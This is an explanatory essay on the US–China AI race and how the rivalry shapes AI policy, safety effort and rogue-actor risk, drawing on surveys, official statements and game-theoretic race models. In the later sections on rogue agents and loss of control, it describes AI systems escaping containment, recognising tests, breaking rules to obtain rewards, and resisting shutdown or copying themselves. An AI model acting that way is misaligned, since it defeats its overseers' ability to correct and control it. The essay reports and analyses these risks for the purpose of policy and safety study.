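# The US–China AI race: how far it directs AI development, and the risk from rogue actors

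## What the claim says and where it came from

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into economic and military power. Companies build most of the technology, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The two governments fund research, buy systems for their armed forces, regulate AI, and control imports and exports. Some analysts doubt that "race" is the right word, because the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. But officials in Washington have used it for years, and many of them also claim that rivalry with China decides how AI develops.

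The strong form of that claim is that the rivalry steers AI more than any other factor, including profit, ethics, public opinion and technical limits. The weak form is that it is one major force among several. A few important decisions that officials made because of China are enough to establish the weak form. Testing the strong form requires comparing the rivalry with other factors, for example by asking whether American companies and agencies would change course more if China had no AI industry than if investors lost interest.

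"Steering" can mean influencing how fast AI advances or how much safety effort developers make (the time, money and performance they give up so that a system is less likely to cause disaster). It can also mean influencing whether developers publish their models or keep them closed, how far armed forces use AI, and who gets access to the best models and chips. Rivalry could affect some of these more than others. For example, it could determine who may buy a chip while having little effect on how soon a company releases its next chatbot.

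### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. It consists mostly of parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that training adjusts, little by little, until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. For language models, researchers commonly estimate it as

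C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out a correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need roughly 500 years for that, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

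Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones, so a government can hope to stop them at the border. A trained model's weights are a computer file. If the developer publishes that file, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download it and run it outside the developer's supervision, and nobody can recall the copies. A frontier model is slow and very expensive to build but can be copied quickly at little cost.

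Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but President Donald Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. When he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he means the AI that companies already sell.

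### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks |
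| November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a strong open-weight model; Trump returns to office |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race* |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| July 2026 | Xi calls in Shanghai for international cooperation on AI |
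| September 2026 | Trump resists calls to slow AI development; Xi visits Washington |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi attend the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen |

### What the experts said in 2020

An early and much-read statement of the claim predates ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center asked technologists, executives, policy specialists and activists whether most AI systems would, by 2030, follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good. Of 602 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reported these results and grouped the written explanations into themes. One theme was that global competition, especially between China and the United States, would matter more to the development of AI than any ethical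 issue.

The 68% includes everyone who was pessimistic for any reason, and Rainie and colleagues give no count of the people who raised China, so these two findings don't show that two-thirds of experts blamed the rivalry. They also call the exercise a nonscientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample, whose results represent only the people who replied. The theme about China ranks rivalry above *ethics*, but not above every other influence. In a neighbouring theme, respondents blamed powerful companies and governments with motives other than ethics, and profit comes up throughout the comments. Even under the China heading, the Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber worried about both China's likely uses of AI and American corporations whose main goal is to maximize profits.

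The explanations of how rivalry might crowd out ethics are more useful. J. Scott Marcus, an economist and telecommunications consultant, thought that no global consensus on rules was possible as long as most AI investment took place in the United States and China. Ian Peter, an internet rights activist, pointed to restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei as a sign that trade and geopolitical interests were already taking priority over ethics. Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, without naming China, argued that if a country gives up AI development, its rivals will build AI instead.

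Charles Ess, who studies the ethics of computing at the University of Oslo, predicted a different mechanism, in which Google and its peers would keep defeating outside regulation "in the name of having to succeed in the global competition with China". Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, similarly expected critics to accuse the European Union and other early regulators of slowing innovation, and governments and companies to use that accusation to justify delay. On this account, the rivalry affects AI development because people use it to argue against regulation, and they may have ordinary commercial reasons for doing so. That complicates the strong claim considerably, because a company that invokes China to protect its profits is also evidence that profit shapes AI development.

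Some people who saw an arms race did not think it would end badly. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communications scholar at Bar-Ilan University, worried about what undemocratic countries might do with automated weapons and concluded that governments would move toward international treaties.

Several respondents also brought up malicious users. The futurist Amy Webb described China's export of technology and surveillance systems, then warned of "cells of rogue actors" who could cripple economies by interfering with power or traffic grids. She argued that each attack might look insignificant alone, so governments would have no agreed threshold for responding. Pew Research Center placed her answer under a heading on global politics and rogue actors. Marc Noble, a retired technology administrator, wrote that one bad group would be enough to create a potential catastrophe. Michael Wollowski, a computer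 scientist, thought bad actors were probably already hiring virologists to develop viruses so they could hold the world hostage. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland was more optimistic and expected efforts against malicious actors to succeed eventually. These opinions were each a few sentences long, and none came with evidence about what AI could help malicious users do.

### From Biden's officials to Trump

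Within the American government, the National Security Council took up the idea early. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, assembled a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China could unfold, up to and including war and the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

The most quoted evidence for the strong claim is a January 2025 column from Sullivan's last days in office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It draws on a telephone interview with him and on the columnists' earlier background conversations with what they called Biden's "high command". Those officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the columnists wrote that in private every move and every risk was a calculation about keeping China from getting there first: "Nothing else matters, they basically said."

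That sentence is the columnists' paraphrase of several unnamed officials, as the word "basically" shows, though people often attribute it to Sullivan. Sullivan said something rather different on the record. At a White House briefing a few days earlier, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He said China or Russia would be the easy answer, but chose the speed and scale of AI.

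The private remarks still deserve some weight. Officials who speak without attribution have less reason to perform for voters, and the Biden administration did restrict chip exports, as the columnists point out. But the remarks concern a government's motives, and Sullivan told Axios in the same interview that AI, unlike atomic weapons or the early internet, is being developed outside government by private companies. If he is right, a White House focused only on China would not be enough to make the strong claim true. The companies would also have to be thinking about China, or the government would have to be able to change what they do.

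Sullivan urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework, rather than concluding that the United States should simply move faster. A year later, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) argued that neither country could safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. He cited the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons as the first substantive step.

Trump's version leaves less room for that. In the summer, he told CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need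 to Check AI*, 2026).

Trump returned to the theme in a *60 Minutes* interview after his party lost both houses of Congress in November. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates the interview to 8 November. He said that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, adds that Trump described the contest as one between the United States and China alone. When his interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned industry leaders who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable. He also said, wrongly, that China has no guardrails. Beijing has regulated public generative AI services since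 2023.

The reasoning depends on premises that Trump does not argue for. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, identify two of them. One is that China can reach the most dangerous systems first, despite the substantial US lead in hardware and software, and the other is that it wants to. Feng, who covers the White House for the American broadcaster NPR, observes that Chinese planning documents stress applying AI as fast as possible, and that a model able to turn on humanity would hardly serve Beijing's interests. Trump's advisers reply that China might promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake. That is a serious worry about whether China would keep any agreement, but it does not show that China is trying to build such a system.

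Trump has not said what would count as "winning" the race. It might mean gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. According to the January Axios column, anyone is unlikely to gain one, because both countries would have very advanced AI and others would soon match each breakthrough.

Trump's conduct is another reason to be cautious about the strong claim. Feng notes that he has allowed sales of advanced chips to China because he wants American companies to sell more abroad. If China were his only concern, he would probably have blocked those sales, because a rival needs such chips. Feng says he is also influenced by technology executives, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and by an economy propped up by about $1 trillion of data-centre investment in a single year.

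Xi, by contrast, speaks of cooperation. He said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He offered developing countries help with open-source AI and later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Such cooperation also wins users and influence for Chinese technology, so it is compatible with rivalry. Trump told the Shenzhen summit in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

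Americans agree less about the AI race than the speeches suggest. A second *Behind the Curtain* column from Axios (2025) asserted in June 2025 that Trump, Biden and virtually everyone who studies geopolitics believed the country must keep its lead or face a world dominated by China. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 American adults a year later, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

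### Rogue actors and rogue AI agents

A rogue actor is a person, group or outlaw state that would use AI for serious harm and that ordinary law or deterrence does little to restrain. Examples include a gang that extorts hospitals and a terrorist cell that wants a pathogen, both of which are non-state actors, meaning that they do not act for a government. A rogue AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that acts without authorization, for instance by breaking out of the computer environment its developer placed it in. Police and sanctions can reach rogue actors, but a rogue agent may do harm that nobody intended, so guarding against it calls for better training, containment and monitoring. The two can overlap, as when a criminal deliberately releases an agent, but the criminal is still the one to stop.

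The rivalry affects the risk from rogue actors because almost none of them could build a frontier model, so they depend on what richer and more capable organizations make and how well those organizations guard it. If competition brings a dangerous ability forward by a year, criminals may also get it earlier. If a company or country publishes weights to win users abroad, the people who download them will include some it would never have accepted as customers. If developers neglect security in their hurry, their models will be easier to steal. Sullivan listed "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons" first among the possible consequences of failure.

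Rivalry can also work in the opposite direction. A government that sees its best models as strategic assets has good reason to guard their weights and keep chips from foreign buyers, and some of these protections also keep criminals out. They may not hold for long. The January Axios column predicted that countries would use hacking and spying to get whatever they could not develop themselves, and cited how soon the Soviet Union matched the American atomic and hydrogen bombs. Someone with a stolen or downloaded copy of a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, whereas the Soviet Union needed reactors, uranium and many physicists to build its bombs.

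## How a race can reduce safety effort

Developers in a hurry may neglect safety as well as security. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, fixing the problems found and holding back a release all take time, and a competitor that skips these steps may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model that is the best-known attempt to work out how much a race reduces safety. It was written as a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016.

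### Cutting safety to win

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses its safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. So a team can make up for being 0.1 less capable than its rival by cutting its safety effort by 0.1.

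The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by cutting back on safety, but if it is close to 0, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

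Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research in 2013, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The teams are alike, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

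To find s, imagine that one team cuts its safety effort by a tiny amount ε. The cut changes the winner only if the team's capability lies within ε below that of its best rival. Wherever the best rival stands, the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning safely is worth 1 and letting the rival win safely is worth 1 − e, so taking the rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

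se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne)

If μ is larger than ne, the formula gives a number above 1, and the teams choose s = 1. This matches the result in the paper.

With μ = 1, two teams that regard each other's success as a disaster (e = 1) choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Two teams with e = 0.5 choose s = 1, so there is no disaster.

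When the two bitter rivals both choose complete safety (s = 1), each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one drops to s = 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while its rival's falls to about 0.41. The rival then has good reason to match the cut, which leaves both with 0.45. Each team can keep gaining from similar cuts until both reach s = 0.5, where each expects only 0.25, half of what it would expect if neither had cut safety. Neither team moves from there, because moving alone to either s = 0.4 or s = 0.6 would lower its expected payoff to 0.24.

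The formula also separates hostility from the number of competitors, which people often conflate when they talk about the AI race. Hostility between Washington and Beijing would raise e, whereas a crowded market raises n. Five companies with only moderate enmity (e = 0.5) choose s = 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 that two bitter enemies choose. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the enmity value of 0.5 is only an example, but it shows that a race can be dangerous even if China isn't part of it.

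### When teams know where they stand

Most people would expect better information to make a race safer. In this model it does the opposite.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety effort just below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader limits its safety effort to Δ/e, or to the maximum of 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety effort is only 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

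Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take more precautions than weak ones, because they can expect to win without cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
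| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race is always safest when teams do not know where they stand. A team without that knowledge must choose one level of safety for every race it might be in, including the many in which it is comfortably ahead and cutting safety would only add risk. A team that knows a rival is right behind can ignore those cases and cut safety sharply.

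Either of the other two columns can be the safer one. When enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for every team to know about all the teams than for each to know only about itself, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no reason to take risks. When μ is higher, private knowledge is safer, because the winner is reckless only if every team is weak.

AI companies now publish test scores with most of their releases, so they know much more about each other than they did in 2013, though they know less about rivals' unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep such information to themselves when enmity is high. But they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and two countries that want to stop racing will each need to know what the other is doing.

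### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing and ask how careful each will be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether two countries would accelerate at all. In this study for RAND, an American research organization, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

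The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers catastrophes such as misuse, war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

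By accelerating, then, a country improves its chance of getting A instead of B. The expected benefit, which can be called g, is

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The result depends on whether g is larger or smaller than c. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so g = 2. The table shows the expected payoffs for a low and a high cost of acceleration, with the United States' payoff listed first and China's second.

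| What the two countries do | Low cost (c = 1) | High cost (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Only China accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

With the low cost, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating, both if China holds back (a payoff of 7 instead of 6) and if China accelerates (5 instead of 3). China is in the same position. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

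With the high cost, the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the other gets nothing. The United States prefers to hold back if China does (a payoff of 6 instead of 5) and to accelerate if China does (3 instead of 1). Holding back together is an equilibrium, and so is racing. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

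Their payoffs also show how much trust is necessary. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, it does better by holding back too when q is greater than g/c. With c = 3, it must be more than two-thirds confident that China will hold back, and with c = 10, more than one-fifth. With c = 1, the required probability would be above 2, which is impossible, so holding back is never the better choice and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

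People disagree about which game this is because they disagree about how much a country gains by being first, how far acceleration helps it get there, and how dangerous acceleration is. Each government's choice depends on its own estimate of the danger. A president who plays down calls for a slowdown, as Trump did in September 2026, is acting as though c were smaller than g.

A popular argument for building advanced AI is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets this as a claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the argument supports only half of that claim. It gives a country a reason to build if its rival is building, and a country would have the same reason in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country also wants to build when it is sure that its rival will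 not.

Abraham and colleagues then spread the game over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and meanwhile the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Each earns C if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If they fix their pace at the start, holding back together is an equilibrium when

(g − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F

Even a prisoner's dilemma can therefore end in restraint, provided that AGI is far away and the slower path yields more in the meantime. But the faster path probably yields more, because a faster developer usually has better products to sell. In the original stag hunt with c = 3, breaking an agreement lowers a country's payoff by 1. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.2 a round, the country can expect to gain 1.8 over the nine rounds expected before AGI arrives. This commercial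 gain is larger than the loss, so restraint fails and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

Two countries can do better if each responds to what the other has done. For example, both might hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat works only if each can detect cheating and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, they would cheat in the last round, so they would have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and so on back to the first.

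### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage and thought the free world's survival depended on getting it before China.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would help with safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which disagrees with him, quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. A country that was well ahead could use some of its lead to slow down at that point and work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend. It could then negotiate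 international safety rules from a position of strength.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety effort is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions until they are complete. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-week lead, can spend six months on extra tests and stay ahead. But speeding up widens a country's lead only if its rival doesn't speed up too. If both do, the gap stays the same and they reach dangerous systems sooner, with less time to study them.

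*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out other reasons to go fast before arguing against racing. If AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, it would be better to have it earlier. Slowing AI might also slow alignment research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may eventually use them as assistants. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

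This last point counts against the view that every month of delay adds a month of safety. If researchers can learn most of what they need only from the next model, they gain little by waiting to build it. But this is a weaker reason to skip tests once the model exists, and a close race encourages developers to skip them.

Aschenbrenner's plan needs several more things to go right. According to Rendall and colleagues, he seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence before China started a war to prevent it. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator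 in the United States as well.

I would put most weight on the willingness to spend the lead.

A government seldom knows how large its lead over a rival is, and if it thinks the lead could be three months or a year, it will be tempted to assume three months and keep going.

### The case against racing

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

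If all this is true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think that China might refrain if it believed it could still win. For China to believe that, the race would have to be very close, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Spying creates the same problem, because a rival that steals the research or the weights can keep up. This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, whose argument requires a lead that leaves time for safety work without provoking an attack.

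Their argument about control starts from the same premise. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage, so such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Control is hardest during a leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and researchers have little time to invent new ones. The larger the advantage a country expects from winning, the greater the risk of losing control it should expect. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country, which would undermine the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

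Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough confidence to hold back.

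The numbers are only illustrative, however, and another example in the same paper favors building. In it, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence, thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about survival would build, accepting a 10% risk of destroying humanity to avoid a 20% risk of an equally bad result. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. So the trust required to hold back ranges from 11% to 90%, depending on how dangerous leaders think their own project is.

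Whether inspectors could provide that much confidence depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres, which other countries can see from outside without learning military secrets. They think AI in general would be much harder to control because its civilian and military uses look alike. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips.

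Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from what supporters of racing usually believe: AGI is possible soon, it would bring a decisive advantage, a country's safety depends on who gets it, and rivals are racing or soon will be. They describe five ways racing could still lead to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could seize power, or people could use obedient AI to dominate the world. Fear of a rival's AGI could start a war. A series of smaller shocks could bring down society, or humans could gradually hand over control without any single system disobeying.

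These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a person who dismisses one must still answer the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. But some of these dangers would exist at any speed of development, and only the additional risk from racing counts against racing. If careful development carried a 20% risk and a race 23%, a government that feared Chinese domination might well accept the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on speed itself causing much of the risk, by leaving less time for precautions and for society to adapt.

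They admit that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they don't think this is certain, and they point out that each country influences the other's choice. In the RAND game, q is a fixed belief about China, but in reality an American crash programme would lower it. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If it could not, the difference between A and B would be smaller and the reason to race weaker.

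Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. A secret project would be hard to see, so this evidence cannot rule one out, but it is a reason not to treat a Chinese race as certain.

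Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned about loss of control. They argue that AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a race favours less careful developers. A race also takes money and time away from alignment research and discourages rivals from working on it together. Alignment remains unsolved. Training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why it does it, and systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Some already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. A country would gain nothing by finishing first if its superintelligence had the wrong goals. Such a system would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

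How likely this is remains very uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar concluded in a review that year that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. The argument can hold even if loss of control is improbable, as long as racing makes it noticeably more likely and the loss would be so great that even a modest increase in risk outweighs the benefit of being first.

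Some leaders might gamble anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues do not consider. Their formula still works for such values, and two teams with e = 2 and μ = 1 would choose a safety effort of 0.25.

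### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that the catastrophic cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a race that its rival has started. If the second country to accelerate instead added a further cost of 3 for everyone, the United States would get 0 in the high-cost game by joining China and 1 by holding back, so it would do better to hold back even if China races. In a later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

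The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If the United States believes c is 1 and China believes it is 3, the United States will accelerate regardless of what China does. China would have preferred mutual restraint, but it will accelerate too once it expects the United States to do so. Abraham and colleagues name such differences in perception as a limitation of their model. They also note that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about putting them to use, in which case the two are not competing for quite the same thing.

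Both models are too simple because they include only the disadvantages of safety work. Customers want reliable products, and an accident can turn the public against a developer and slow it down. Safety research can also help a rival without harming the country that shares it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, since none of them benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

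Both models also have a single finish line, whereas real developers release one system after another, can learn from minor failures, and sometimes do well by copying whoever went first. But those lessons may come too late if one system suddenly leaps ahead, so this objection has less force against Aschenbrenner or Katzke and Futerman than against people who expect gradual progress.

Abraham and colleagues treat each country as one player whose government sets the pace, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be countries or companies. In the United States, companies decide how long to test a model, and a company that cuts its tests short may be worried about another American company. The mathematics is the same in either case, so only evidence about what laboratories do can show how much of the pressure comes from China.

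## How the rivalry shapes law and public spending

Companies build most of the models, so a government that wants to win a race has to work through them. It can fund research, speed up construction, remove rules that slow developers down, or impose new rules. Speeches about China affect AI development only when they lead to measures like these, and often they don't, because legislatures refuse to act, courts are slow, or officials have other goals as well.

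### Plans and money

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had sought safety testing and civil rights protections, and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House published the resulting AI Action Plan in July. It focused on faster innovation and national AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026), and directed federal agencies to streamline their AI rules.

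A plan like this provides no money, because only Congress can appropriate it, but the White House can speed up permits. In December 2025 Trump said that companies would be able to build their own power plants for data centres and would get "rapid approvals", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Developers had asked for this kind of help. Anthropic had warned the White House in March that American companies might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy. The rivalry gave both the White House and developers a good argument for faster permits, though companies short of electricity would want them even if China had no AI industry.

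The US government also supports research directly. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI-assisted science. In the order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

China's 2017 plan set a goal of world-leading "theories, technologies, and applications" by 2030, so it covered both research and use. Xi's speeches put more emphasis on technologies that China might not be able to buy. He told the Politburo in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and foundational software. But the official headline on the 2025 speech also included a call for a strong orientation toward applications.

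Recent Chinese programmes put more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025, the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The guidelines set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party called for carrying out AI Plus in full in its proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030.

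Roughly speaking, Washington removes obstacles for companies that are already spending heavily on frontier models, while Beijing pushes factories, hospitals and offices to use existing models and directs research toward technology that the US might withhold. The rivalry explains the push for Chinese chips far better than it explains the adoption targets, which a government with an ageing workforce and no foreign rival might well set too.

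### The deregulation argument

Removing rules costs a government almost nothing, which makes it an attractive way to compete. Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of a race has become a standard reason for removing them. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, and that a country should therefore win first and write the rules afterwards.

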